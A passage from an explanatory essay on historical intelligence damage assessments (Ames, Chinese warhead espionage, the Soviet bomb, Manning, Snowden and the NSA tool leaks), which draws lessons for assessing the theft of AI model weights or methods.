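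It helps investigators to list each loss with its date and the names of everyone who could have caused it. When they catch a spy, they can check whether he knew enough to cause each loss and whether he passed on the information in time. If either is false, the loss needs another explanation. Even if both are true, they show only that he could have caused the loss, so the other names should stay on the list. The same method would work for a series of computer break-ins after a model leaks, some of which may have begun before the leak.

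### Reports from sources under Soviet control

The KGB can gain more from a caught agent by keeping him alive and telling him what to report, because the CIA may go on believing him. The damage assessment on Ames found that this had happened, and that the CIA had passed some of these reports to senior officials without a warning about their source.

CIA director R. James Woolsey started the assessment less than three weeks after Ames's arrest, with *Letter to Richard L. Haver from R. James Woolsey* (1994). Haver's team took a year and a half and sorted the CIA's Soviet agents by how likely the KGB was to have found them. The team was suspicious of reports from agents whom Ames admitted betraying but who had kept reporting. Some of these reports were probably true, since a controlled agent needs to supply some real information to be believed. The team generally trusted agents whom neither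 Ames nor Moscow seemed to have uncovered. It had the most trouble with agents whom Ames might have betrayed or helped the KGB identify.

Woolsey's successor, John Deutch, announced the results on October 31, 1995, in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (Deutch, 1995). He said the most troubling finding was that readers did not know that some of their most sensitive reports came from sources the CIA knew or suspected were under Soviet or Russian control.

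The team identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 for review. Many came from controlled sources, and some of these carried a warning, but 95 reports from known or suspected double agents carried no warning. For 35 of the 95, the CIA had believed at the time that Moscow controlled the source. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate committee, said that 11 of the 35 had gone to presidents. In December, Deutch said only that at least three of the 95 had featured in reports to the president.

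The CIA's rules allowed officers to pass on such material if they clearly described the source as questionable, according to The Spokesman-Review. Mid-level officers left the warnings out because they thought they had already removed the disinformation. Some allegedly also feared that a warning would distract readers from valuable intelligence. The officers had little reason to discourage the Pentagon, their best customer, which was pressing for more Soviet military information. The inspector general recommended holding 12 officers responsible, all but one of whom had retired. Deutch said he would have dismissed two of them if they had still worked for the CIA.

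Members of Congress suggested that the reports had distorted billions of dollars of military spending, perhaps including the F-22 fighter. The Pentagon reviewed its decisions and reported that the tainted intelligence had not shaped any policy or weapons purchase "in and of itself". In December, Deutch said that the effect on some programs was negligible and on others "measurable, but only on the margin". According to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), he also told Congress that the material had played "a substantial role in shaping the debate". Specter quoted a defense official who put the cost of speeding up purchases at about $200 million. Specter and the committee's vice chairman also objected that Haver's team had not reviewed every suspect report and had left out the State Department.

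The Pentagon's finding means less than it seems to, because almost no report could have decided a purchase by itself. Intelligence officials themselves said that nobody would buy a weapon solely because of a spy's report. A damage assessor needs to know what the Pentagon would have bought without the tainted reports, and when. Deutch's answer, that the reports made a difference at the margin, is more useful because it allows for a partial effect. Even a marginal effect can be expensive, since 1 percent of a $20 billion program is $200 million.

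## US nuclear weapon designs obtained by China, assessed in 1999

In 1995 a Chinese citizen approached the CIA outside China and handed over a number of documents. One was an official Chinese paper with design information on the W-88, the small, tapered nuclear warhead that American Trident submarines carry, and technical details of about half a dozen other warheads. By mid-1996 the CIA had determined that Chinese intelligence was secretly directing this "walk-in". According to the Cox Committee's *Cox Report Overview* (1999), American analysts still concluded that the paper contained real US design information.

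The 1999 assessors had to judge how far stolen knowledge had sped up another country's secret weapons program. This was harder than the assessment after Ames, when assessors could ask the Pentagon what it had bought because of the tainted reports. If a rival stole an AI developer's methods, the developer would similarly have to judge how far they had sped up the rival's work.

The Cox committee, a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox of California, finished a classified report in January 1999 and recommended a full damage assessment. In February George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, gave the job to Robert Walpole, the intelligence agencies' senior analyst for nuclear programs.

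### What the intelligence agencies found

Walpole's team included intelligence analysts, the FBI and weapon designers from the American nuclear laboratories. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), they went through China's nuclear weapons program looking for where American information had played a part. Walpole told them to distinguish what they knew, what they didn't know, what they couldn't know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. Separating what they didn't know from what they couldn't know is useful because more spying or interviews might fill the first kind of gap.

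The U.S. Intelligence Community published its *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* on April 21. It concluded that China had obtained by espionage at least basic design information on several modern American reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere, including the one for the W-88. China had also obtained design concepts, including some for the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. The team could not determine the full extent of the loss and did not know whether China had any blueprints. It thought China had more likely used the information to "inform" its own designs than to copy American ones.

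The stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons by helping it concentrate on the approaches that worked. This can save a lot of time even without a blueprint. For example, if designers have four possible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes two years to try, trying them one at a time will take five years on average. A stolen hint that identifies the right one cuts this to two. If the program could afford to try all four at once, the hint would save it money but no time.

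China's deployed forces, however, showed no apparent modernization as a result. China had long been able to put several independently aimed warheads on its largest missile but hadn't done so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, President Clinton had said two weeks earlier that China had "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years. His statement covered only deployed weapons, so it could be true even if the thefts had greatly helped the next generation of weapons.

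The team also did not know whether China had passed the secrets on. It warned that China might be less concerned about sharing its older technology now that it had something better. An AI company that steals a strong model might similarly become more willing to give away its previous one.

The published findings don't include an estimate of how much time China gained. "Probably accelerated" could mean three months or ten years, so readers were free to interpret it as they preferred.

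### The review by Admiral Jeremiah's panel

In March Tenet had asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to lead an outside review panel. Its other five members included Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, and John Foster, a nuclear weapons expert. The panel read the assessment, questioned the team, discussed it and agreed with it, according to the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999). The panel then helped write the unclassified findings.

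A review like this is less likely to catch missing evidence than bad reasoning. The panel had only about three weeks between the team's deadline and publication, and in its note it describes no investigation of its own. Tenet, who had commissioned the assessment, also chose the reviewers.

The panel recommended watching how China tried to fill the gaps in its program, as a sign of where the program was going. After a theft of AI weights, an assessor can likewise list what the thief still lacks and watch for attempts to get it.

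The panel also argued that earlier losses had mattered less because American research kept the United States ahead of anyone using its secrets, and that the same loss did more damage as that research declined. This is a good argument about military advantage, but it doesn't apply to every hazard. A leaked model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after its developer builds a better model, unless the new model improves the defenses.

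### Why nobody could separate the sources

China had learned from espionage, contacts with foreign scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified American documents, and its own research. The agencies wrote that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined."

Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos intelligence official who repeatedly visited Chinese nuclear sites, came to a similar view. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*, he said China had built its technology "one graduate student at a time", though he thought espionage had helped too.

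Better evidence would not have fully solved the problem. If a physicist uses a stolen measurement to determine which of two published theories is correct, the result depends on both the theft and the publications, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

An assessor can estimate how much time China gained from the stolen information without working out how much each source contributed. The assessor asks when China would have had the same warhead using only its other sources. The estimate may have to be a wide range, but even "between one and five years" would have given Congress more information than "probably accelerated".

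### The Cox committee and its critics

The Cox committee published a declassified version of its report on May 25, 1999. It was much more alarming than the intelligence agencies' assessment, which the Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained had been "lost in the political firestorm". In December, scholars at Stanford University replied to the committee with a critique, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, wrote its chapter on nuclear weapons.

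| Claim by the Cox Committee | Panofsky's reply | Intelligence agencies, April 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| China stole classified information on seven warheads, including every type on US ballistic missiles | The committee gave details only for the W-88 and the W-70, a neutron bomb | At least basic information on several weapons; full extent unknown |
| The secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own" | Not credible, because China's weapons were considerably less advanced | "Significant deficiencies" remained |
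| Without the secrets, China could hardly have built and tested small warheads before it gave up testing in 1996 | No evidence traced any Chinese weapon to American secrets | Espionage probably accelerated the program, by an unknown amount |
| China's next generation of weapons would use elements of the stolen designs | New designs would need tests that China had promised not to conduct | China probably used the information in its own designs |
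| No country had ever deployed a neutron bomb | Wrong, because the United States had | China obtained neutron bomb concepts |
| New Chinese weapons could shift the regional balance of power | Even the worst case was not a significant military concern | An "important contribution" to China's ability to strike back |

The committee's nine members had approved the report unanimously, but their vote is a poor measure of how strong the evidence was. Panofsky reported that Democratic leaders had decided not to turn the report into a political fight. Spratt, one of the members, later corrected the error about neutron bombs in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*.

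Panofsky was right that the committee had published very little evidence for its broadest claims. But he could not see the classified evidence, so his criticism does not show that the claims were false.

Panofsky's last reply in the table is about hazard more than capability. China had about twenty missiles that could reach the United States, and small warheads would mainly allow it to put missiles on trucks, where they would be harder to destroy. He thought this would make a crisis safer, since China would have less reason to fear losing its missiles in a first strike. His argument assumes that China would keep a small force and not want to strike first.

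The committee's phrase "virtually impossible" was too strong, but its point about timing in 1996 is important. China stopped its declared nuclear tests that year. Even if stolen information sped up its work by only a year, that could have let China finish a fully tested warhead it otherwise would never have had. The amount of time gained can therefore understate the damage when an opportunity is about to end. Similarly, getting a dangerous AI model a week early helps a hacker a great deal if the software company is about to fix the flaw he wants to exploit.

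### What later evidence shows about China's warheads

Hui Zhang, a Chinese-trained physicist at Harvard, reconstructed China's 46 nuclear tests from open sources in a 2025 book. He gives China's designers more credit than either side did in 1999. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, reports Zhang's figures for two small warheads. China tested one, the "535", in 1992 for its DF-31 mobile missile. It weighed 210 kilograms and yielded 425 kilotons, and Zhang rates it 80 percent as efficient as the W-88. China developed the other, which Zhang calls the "5×5", between 1992 and 1996. It weighed 95 kilograms and yielded 95 kilotons.

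If Zhang is right, the Cox committee was correct that China had developed modern small warheads, and Panofsky underestimated them. Panofsky knew that China had tested something possibly similar to the W-88, but he doubted that the DF-31 would carry a new, untested warhead, although China had tested a new warhead seven years before.

*Cox Report*, an online encyclopedia entry, summarizes Zhang's case that the designs mostly did not come from espionage. Chinese scientists had mastered gas boosting, which uses hydrogen isotopes to make a warhead's trigger smaller and more powerful, years before the alleged theft of data on it. A group of Los Alamos scientists also re-examined the walk-in's papers and concluded that these were specifications for companies making reentry vehicles and contained "fairly basic" secrets.

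Some of Zhang's chronology is less conclusive. He says that the physicist Yu Min had used news reports to settle on an approach to the neutron bomb by 1978, but the Cox committee dated the W-70 theft to the late 1970s, so the theft could have come first. The committee placed the W-88 theft between 1984 and 1992. A theft in 1984 would have left eight years to use the information in the 535, but one in 1992 would probably have come too late.

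Schneider, a former Pentagon official, suspects that the 535 is a Chinese version of the W-88 and the 5×5 a version of another American warhead, the W-76. Their similar performance is weak evidence for this, because anyone trying to fit a powerful warhead into a narrow missile faces the same physical constraints. Hu Side, who ran China's weapons laboratory, said its approach was the only logical one, though he had an obvious reason to deny copying. Shared details that the physics did not require would be better evidence. Similarly, an AI developer that suspects copying should check whether the rival model makes the same peculiar mistakes as its own, because similar test scores are weak evidence.

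Zhang concludes that public information cannot show which ideas, if any, China took from American secrets, but he thinks Chinese experts must have done most of the calculations and engineering themselves.

The finding about deployed forces was accurate in 1999 but is now out of date. China had about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 by 2025, according to US government estimates cited in *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao attributes the expansion to China's wealth, its military's ambitions and Xi Jinping's decisions. Under Deng Xiaoping, by contrast, China developed a neutron bomb but decided not to deploy it. A capability can go unused for decades until a new leader wants it, so a finding of "no change so far" should come with a date for reassessment.

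### How much sooner the Soviet bomb came

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that the Soviet designers chose to copy that bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. This case should be easier to assess than China's, since the recipient admits to having copied the design.

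Estimates of how much spying sped up the Soviet bomb vary. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped it up by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly.

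These estimates differ partly because they cover different spies, and some spies were still unknown at the time. Historians identified Seborer, a fourth Soviet spy in the American project, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Counting him doesn't necessarily increase the total time gained, because he may have passed on information that Fuchs had already supplied.

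The Soviet Union was also slow to use the intelligence it had. In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a British report explaining that an atomic bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. The Soviet bomb project remained small until August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Stalin made the project his highest priority. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people.

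The biggest complication is that a bomb needs nuclear material as well as a design. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Soviet scientists would have needed five years to design a bomb on their own but only three with Fuchs's help, while making the plutonium took four years either way. If the two jobs run side by side, the slower one determines when the bomb is ready:

time gained = max(5, 4) − max(3, 4) = 5 − 4 = 1 year

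Fuchs would have saved two years of design work but brought the bomb forward by only one year. If the plutonium had taken six years, he would not have brought the bomb forward.

The Soviet bomb project had serious trouble with materials. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Its scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly said this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later they had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947, so the test that astonished Americans was behind schedule. The Americans' surprise was therefore poor evidence of how much the spies had helped.

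To estimate the damage, an assessor needs to estimate both how much time the thief gained and how hazardous the capability is during that time. If a capability creates a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, having it eighteen months sooner adds roughly 3 percentage points to the total risk. For AI, when the thief would have caught up anyway depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the stolen one.

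### What a recipient needs besides a design

Panofsky pointed out that China would still have to develop any stolen design, turn it into a usable weapon, manufacture it and probably test it. He also doubted the value of stolen computer codes, because American scientists had adjusted them to fit particular American weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon based on foreign codes.

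Skilled people are just as important. The Soviet Union had strong physicists who recognized that the stolen British report was serious work. Even they had to repeat much of the research, because Kurchatov couldn't reveal where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of work as if they were his own, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), and his colleagues investigated them independently.

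The closest AI equivalent of a warhead design is a secret method for training a model. To use it, a thief needs enough chips, engineers who can run them and the know-how to work out why a large training run is failing. Small trial runs take the place of nuclear tests. If the thief is short of chips, a better method may save little time unless it also reduces the computation needed for training.

Stolen weights are more like a finished bomb than a bomb design, because the expensive training is already done and the thief needs only enough hardware and skill to run the model. Materials are also a weaker barrier than they were for Stalin. His program had to produce its own plutonium, whereas a thief may be able to rent chips from a cloud company.

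## The documents taken by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden

The argument over China's warheads concerned a small number of stolen designs, but Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden each took so many documents that the number became the best-known fact about the case. The number of documents taken is a poor measure of damage, and in Snowden's case officials were not sure what they had counted.

Manning, a US Army private working as an intelligence analyst in Baghdad, gave about 700,000 files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. In July 2010 WikiLeaks posted tens of thousands of military reports from Afghanistan. In October it added about 400,000 from Iraq, and in November it began publishing cables that American diplomats had sent to Washington. Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave journalists secret files, which they began publishing in June 2013.

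### What the Manning task force found

Within two days of the first release, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Brigadier General Robert Carr to set up a task force at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. More than 20 agencies went through over 740,000 pages line by line, and the task force finished its final report in June 2011. After a lawsuit, BuzzFeed News published a redacted copy of the 107-page report in 2017 with its article *Secret Government Report*. The government had blacked out more than half of it.

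The task force had "high confidence" that the release of the Iraq documents would have "no direct personal impact" on current and former US leaders in Iraq. It expected the release of the Afghan documents to have no "significant impact" on US operations but saw the potential for "serious damage" to informants, other Afghans and the collection of intelligence.

BuzzFeed News summed this up as no real harm to US interests, but the findings it quotes don't go that far. The Iraq finding is about American leaders, and an Iraqi who had helped them could still have been in great danger. The executive summary, as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*, states that the lives of cooperating Afghans, Iraqis and other foreign contacts "have been placed at increased risk".

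None of the published passages gives a separate overall finding on the diplomatic cables. The task force also wrote memos on individual countries, some of which the Defense Intelligence Agency later released. In its December 2010 memo on Belgium, the task force reported that the foreign minister had played down the leak because much of the content was "actually already known". He also said that another foreign minister had refused to answer a question for fear of reading about it on the internet. The first remark suggests that the cables added little to what newspapers had printed. The second concerns the effect on future conversations, which a review of the leaked pages can't measure. The memo has a section on the possible loss of diplomatic contacts, but the government withheld its contents.

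The task force also finished its final report in June, before WikiLeaks had published most of its cables. By WikiLeaks' count, it had published about 20,000 of its 251,287 cables by the start of August 2011, and it released another 133,887 late that month. The task force could read the unpublished cables, but it could not yet observe how people would react to them.

Some of the damage from the cables was invisible to the public. In the National Security Archive's *FOIA Release Reveals Fusion Cell Assessment of 2010 WikiLeaks Impact* (2020), analysts at US Cyber Command, the military's computer warfare headquarters, concluded that the cables revealed which malware, internet addresses and domains the United States had linked to foreign hackers. The analysts expected the hackers to switch to new ones. Researchers soon connected at least one cable to Operation Aurora, an attack on more than 30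 companies that led Google to review its presence in China. Hackers who switch tools become harder to track, and investigators may never learn which attacks they missed. The released text doesn't show how far the analysts' forecast came true.

### Sorting documents by what they reveal

The best public example of how to sort a large leak comes from the Joint IED Defeat Organization, a Pentagon body that worked against roadside bombs. US Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, asked it what insurgents could learn from the leaked reports about bombs. The organization's slides are among the papers from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

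The Afghan set was small enough for analysts to read all 3,970 reports. They marked 793 as possible compromises and rated 183 of those as high severity.

The Iraq set had about 111,000 usable records. Analysts read a random sample of 1,890, and none read more than about 300, so that fatigue would not make their judgments drift. A computer program then searched all 111,000 for the kinds of compromise the analysts had found. When they noticed a new kind, the team added it to the search and ran the program again, more than 20 times in all.

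The program marked about 40 percent of the records as compromises, and the readers marked 36 percent of their sample. The team treated this as close agreement, but the 4-point gap is larger than the sample's stated margin of 3 points, so the program probably marked slightly too many records. Across all 111,000 records, the gap amounts to more than 4,000.

| Severity | What the record could show insurgents | Iraq records |
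|---|---|---|
| High | How the coalition collected intelligence, or what it understood about the insurgents' connections | 14,000 |
| Medium | Procedures they might observe and possibly counter | 19,000 |
| Low | Procedures they could easily observe but not easily counter | 11,000 |
| None | Nothing of use | About 67,000 |

These grades include a rough comparison with the baseline, because an insurgent learns little from a report of something he could have seen from the roadside. They also help Central Command prioritize its work. The team recommended starting with the high-severity records, especially those that exposed local people's cooperation, to see who needed protection.

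The team could not assess about 20,000 further records because their summary fields were empty. It also ignored any hints about "special programs", which are secret even from most people with clearances. In the Afghan study, this was because nobody on the team had permission to know about them. Reviewers can't recognize clues to a program they have never heard of, so they may have been most likely to miss the most sensitive compromises.

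The grades describe what a careful reader could learn. They are not evidence that any insurgent read the records or changed his methods.

### The warnings about deaths

Four days after the first release, Gates called the battlefield consequences "potentially severe and dangerous". Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, and his source might already have "the blood of some young soldier" or an Afghan family on their hands. When a reporter asked whether the leak had killed anyone, Mullen talked about the risk to lives, and a reporter objected that this did not answer the question, according to the Department of Defense's 2010 transcript, *DOD News Briefing with Secretary Gates and Adm. Mullen*.

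On August 16, Gates wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the review had so far found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised. *DoD Sees No Intelligence Compromise from Wikileaks Docs* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) notes that this was to be expected, since the documents were marked Secret and the identities of intelligence sources normally appear only at higher classification levels. But the documents did name Afghans who had cooperated with American troops, and the Taliban had announced that they were studying the documents. Gates thought this risk "likely to cause significant harm or damage". WBUR (2010) reported that in October a Pentagon spokesman said the August assessment still held after a more thorough review.

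The cables brought a second round of warnings. On November 29, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the disclosure "puts people's lives in danger", in *Remarks by Secretary of State Hillary Rodham Clinton to the Press* (Clinton, 2010). The next day, Gates called descriptions of a "meltdown" in foreign policy "fairly significantly overwrought" and said he expected the consequences to be "fairly modest". According to the Department of Defense's transcript, he said that other governments dealt with the United States because it was in their interest, and that they had long known it leaked secrets. He recalled that in the 1970s people had feared foreign intelligence services would stop sharing secrets once Congress had access to them, but those fears proved unfounded.

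Gates's July warning was about battlefield reports and the people named in them, while his November remark was about diplomacy. People often quote the November remark as if it retracted the warning, but the leaks could put an Afghan informant in mortal danger without changing relations with France.

Carr testified about the deaths on July 31, 2013, at the hearing to decide Manning's sentence. His task force had found more than 900 Afghan names at risk in over 70,000 files, according to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names* (2013). He knew of one death, that of an Afghan whom the Taliban said they had killed because of his association with information in the leak. Under questioning, Carr acknowledged that the man's name was not in the documents, and the judge said she would disregard the claim. Carr knew of no source in Iraq who had died because the files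 named him.

That leaves the Taliban's statement as the only evidence of a killing, and the Taliban had an obvious reason to frighten anyone thinking of helping the Americans. No known death supported Mullen's remark in July. Gates's written judgment that named people were at risk is harder to fault, because a risk can be real without anyone dying. Some may have lived because the military protected them. Gates said in July that the military had an obligation to do so, but he refused to say how, in case disclosing it made the problem worse.

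In testimony that received less attention, Carr said the leak had "affected our ability to do our mission" and endangered American troops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manning's disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013). Democracy Now!'s *Prosecution Witness* reports that he saw the main harm in worse relations with foreign governments and Afghan villagers. This harm is plausible but very hard to measure, because a villager who decides to stop talking to American patrols doesn't announce it and may have other reasons.

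The 900 names also show why the number of documents is a poor guide to how dangerous a leak is. There was roughly one name for every 80 files, and most of the danger to life probably came from the few files that contained names. If Manning had removed those files, the leak would have been almost as large but much less dangerous.

### The two reports on Snowden

In July 2013 the DIA created a second task force, for the Snowden case, which completed an initial assessment on December 18. The redacted text from the Defense Intelligence Agency (2013) covers non-NSA Defense Department material that Snowden had accessed through NSA's networks. It therefore leaves out the NSA surveillance programs that newspapers were reporting on.

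The task force's most quoted finding is that the "scope of the compromised knowledge" about US intelligence capabilities "is staggering". This describes how much Snowden exposed, which ODNI treats as the subject of an equity review, an inventory that US agencies keep separate from a damage assessment. The task force also called the damage "grave", but the government released no details to support this, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon report calls Snowden leak 'staggering', lacks specifics*. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the 39-page report contains good evidence of harm or only a long list of what was exposed.

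The House Intelligence Committee conducted its own two-year inquiry and unanimously approved the report in September 2016. It published a redacted version that December as *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (House Intelligence Committee, 2016). The committee found that Snowden had done "tremendous damage" to national security and that most of the documents he took concerned military and intelligence programs unrelated to individual privacy.

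The House Intelligence Committee's list of highlights cites a Defense Department review from June 2016 that identified 13 high-risk issues. Eight involved military capabilities that would put American troops at greater risk in a future war "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access to this information". Three years after the leak, the committee was still describing that access as a possibility. It added that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since arriving in Moscow. That makes it more likely that Russia obtained documents from him, but is not evidence of which ones, or of whether he still had any.

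Critics objected to how the committee presented this. The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* called the three-page public summary "aggressively dishonest" and one-sided. It appeared in September, when the committee was still keeping the full text secret, so its author could not test the evidence behind the summary.

### What the figure of 1.5 million counts

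*Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (House Intelligence Committee, 2016) stated that Snowden had fled "after stealing 1.5 million classified documents". Three months later, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (House Intelligence Committee, 2016) changed this to "an estimated 1.5 million". Earlier reports had usually put the number at 1.7 million.

Michael Flynn, the DIA's director, explained the reasoning behind such figures to Congress in February 2014: "Everything that he touched, we assume that he took." According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Lie About Edward Snowden Just Won't Die* (2014), The New York Times wrote that Snowden had "accessed" 1.7 million files and mentioned Flynn's uncertainty a dozen paragraphs later. Fox News' *US official* reported that Snowden had "downloaded" them.

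Keith Alexander, who had just retired as NSA director, said in an interview quoted in The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014) that he didn't think anybody really knew what Snowden had taken with him. He said the NSA could accurately count only the documents Snowden had touched and "may have downloaded", which numbered more than a million.

In June 2014 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, lowered the estimate of what Snowden had taken. "A lot of what he looked at, he couldn't pull down," Clapper told the columnist David Ignatius, according to *Snowden's impact being reassessed* in the Lawrence Journal-World. Clapper still called the damage "profound". Officials had at first feared that Snowden had compromised the networks the military uses to command its forces, but now thought this might have been too extreme.

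By then the agencies had divided the material into three groups. News organizations had published about 300 documents, and officials believed that journalists had received another 200,000. They didn't know where the rest were, or whether Snowden had them at all. The Daily Beast's *Snowden Took Less Than Feared* gives the number in this last group as 1.4 million, and RIA Novosti (2014) gives it as 1.5 million.

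The committee's figure excludes some 374,000 blank documents that Snowden had downloaded from an Army message system, according to emptywheel's *One Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017).

| What the number counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Documents touched and downloaded, with the blank ones | Almost 1.9 million | emptywheel |
| The same, without the blank ones | About 1.5 million | House Intelligence Committee, as explained by emptywheel |
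| Documents that officials believed journalists had | 200,000 | The Daily Beast |
| Documents published by June 2014 | About 300 | The Daily Beast |

The 1.5 million is therefore a count of the documents Snowden touched and downloaded on government networks. How many he took with him is unknown. Officials thought journalists had about one document for every eight in the count, and by June 2014 the press had published about one for every 5,000.

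The same doubt affects the claim that most of the documents had nothing to do with privacy. According to emptywheel's *James Clapper Confirms NSA Engages in Domestic Surveillance*, Clapper told Congress under questioning that less than 10 percent of what Snowden "might potentially have taken" concerned domestic surveillance. If Snowden took only some of the documents he accessed, the share could be quite different.

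emptywheel argues that the blank files prove Snowden downloaded things he never meant to leak. That seems right, but it also helps the officials' case. Someone who copies in bulk can carry off a dangerous file without knowing it, and may later lose control of it.

Critics mainly complained that officials had presented an assumption as a finding. The Freedom of the Press Foundation cites a Wall Street Journal article that used the 1.7 million figure to argue that Snowden was working for a foreign government. According to emptywheel's *Congressional Priorities for Defense Intelligence Agency* (2015), government papers obtained by the journalist Jason Leopold show that officials gave members of Congress talking points about the damage, and that some of those members wanted to discredit Snowden. Caspar Weinberger's declaration against Pollard had been written for a similar use.

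The critics were right about the figure, but not knowing how many documents Snowden took is no reason to think he took few. Even a leak of 200,000 documents to journalists would be one of the largest in American history.

### When to assume the worst

Flynn told NPR in *U.S. knew of 'imminent' move in Crimea, top official says* (2014) that "we have to assume the worst case" and then recommend ways to reduce the risks. This assumption was reasonable because he was deciding what to protect, and a small chance of a large loss is often enough to justify protection.

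Suppose, as a made-up example, that Snowden looked at a file describing a military procedure, and that there is a 10 percent chance an enemy will get it. If the enemy gets it and the procedure stays the same, the loss will be $50 million. Changing the procedure costs $1 million and removes the danger. The expected loss from doing nothing is

0.10 × $50 million = $5 million

so the military should change the procedure, just as it would if it knew that the enemy had the file.

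Suppose there are 1,000 such files. The worst-case loss is $50 billion, the expected loss without precautions is $5 billion, and changing all the procedures costs $1 billion. An official who reports $50 billion as the damage has overstated the expected loss tenfold, even though he was right to change every procedure. The $1 billion is a cost of the leak, and the military has to pay it even if Snowden took none of the files. The assessment should list it separately, because it results from not knowing what he took.

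The case for acting at once is strongest when a precaution is easy and the loss it could prevent is irreversible. Examples include replacing a code that an enemy may have and warning an Afghan whose name is in a leaked file. Waiting to warn him until there was proof that the Taliban had read his name would be indefensible.

The assumption is less helpful when there isn't enough money or time to protect everything. If every document counts as lost, officials need something like the bomb analysts' severity grades to decide which to deal with first. A worst-case estimate can also be too low, as NSA's first estimate of the *Pueblo* losses was.

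Suppose an intruder gets into an AI developer's server that holds 40 versions of a model. The logs show that he copied two, but the logs for another five are missing. The developer should replace every password and access key on the server and plan its defenses as though all seven had been taken. Its damage assessment should report that the intruder could reach 40 versions, copied two, and may have copied five more. It should also estimate what he could do with each, because one copy of a strong model without safeguards may matter far more than two copies of a weak one.

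Traffic counts need the same care. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to fraudulent accounts show the scale of the copying campaigns. Measuring how much dangerous help those accounts received would require sorting the exchanges by content, perhaps by reading a random sample and using a program for the rest.

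## The leaked hacking tools of the NSA and the CIA, 2016–2017

In 2016 and 2017 the public learned that the NSA and the CIA had lost hacking tools. Anyone with a copy of some of these tools could use them to break into computers, whereas the documents Manning and Snowden took could do no harm until someone acted on the information in them. These leaks are therefore a closer parallel to a leaked AI model than stolen documents or a captured cipher machine. Security companies also saw some of the attacks that followed, so there is more evidence of use and harm than in the earlier cases.

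### From the first post to WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting hacking tools online and offered the full collection to the highest bidder. It said the tools came from the Equation Group, which, according to CBS News, is security companies' name for the NSA. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that several of the tools relied on. The next month the Shadow Brokers released their last large batch, which included EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer emergency team, dates that release to April 14.

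*Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec, describes many attackers rushing to use the tools after the leak. In May 2017 one of the tools, EternalBlue, helped spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, another worldwide attack, also used some of the leaked tools. Both attacks caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). Axios gave no breakdown, so the figure is useful only as an order of magnitude.

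Investigators have traced serious harm to the leaked tools, which they had not done with the material in the Manning and Snowden cases. But even an exact damage figure would overstate what the leak added, because criminals were already holding files for ransom before 2017, and some of WannaCry's victims might have lost money to a different attack. The damage also depended on how many people had not installed Microsoft's March update, which protected computers from EternalBlue.

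The update itself gave attackers information, because a skilled programmer can study a fix to work out what was broken. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, found that professionals needed a median of 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into a working tool. The Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue between two and six weeks after the update. A few expert groups could therefore have built something similar at about the same time, so the leak may have saved them only weeks, but people without that skill might never have built it.

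### Chinese groups had some of the tools first

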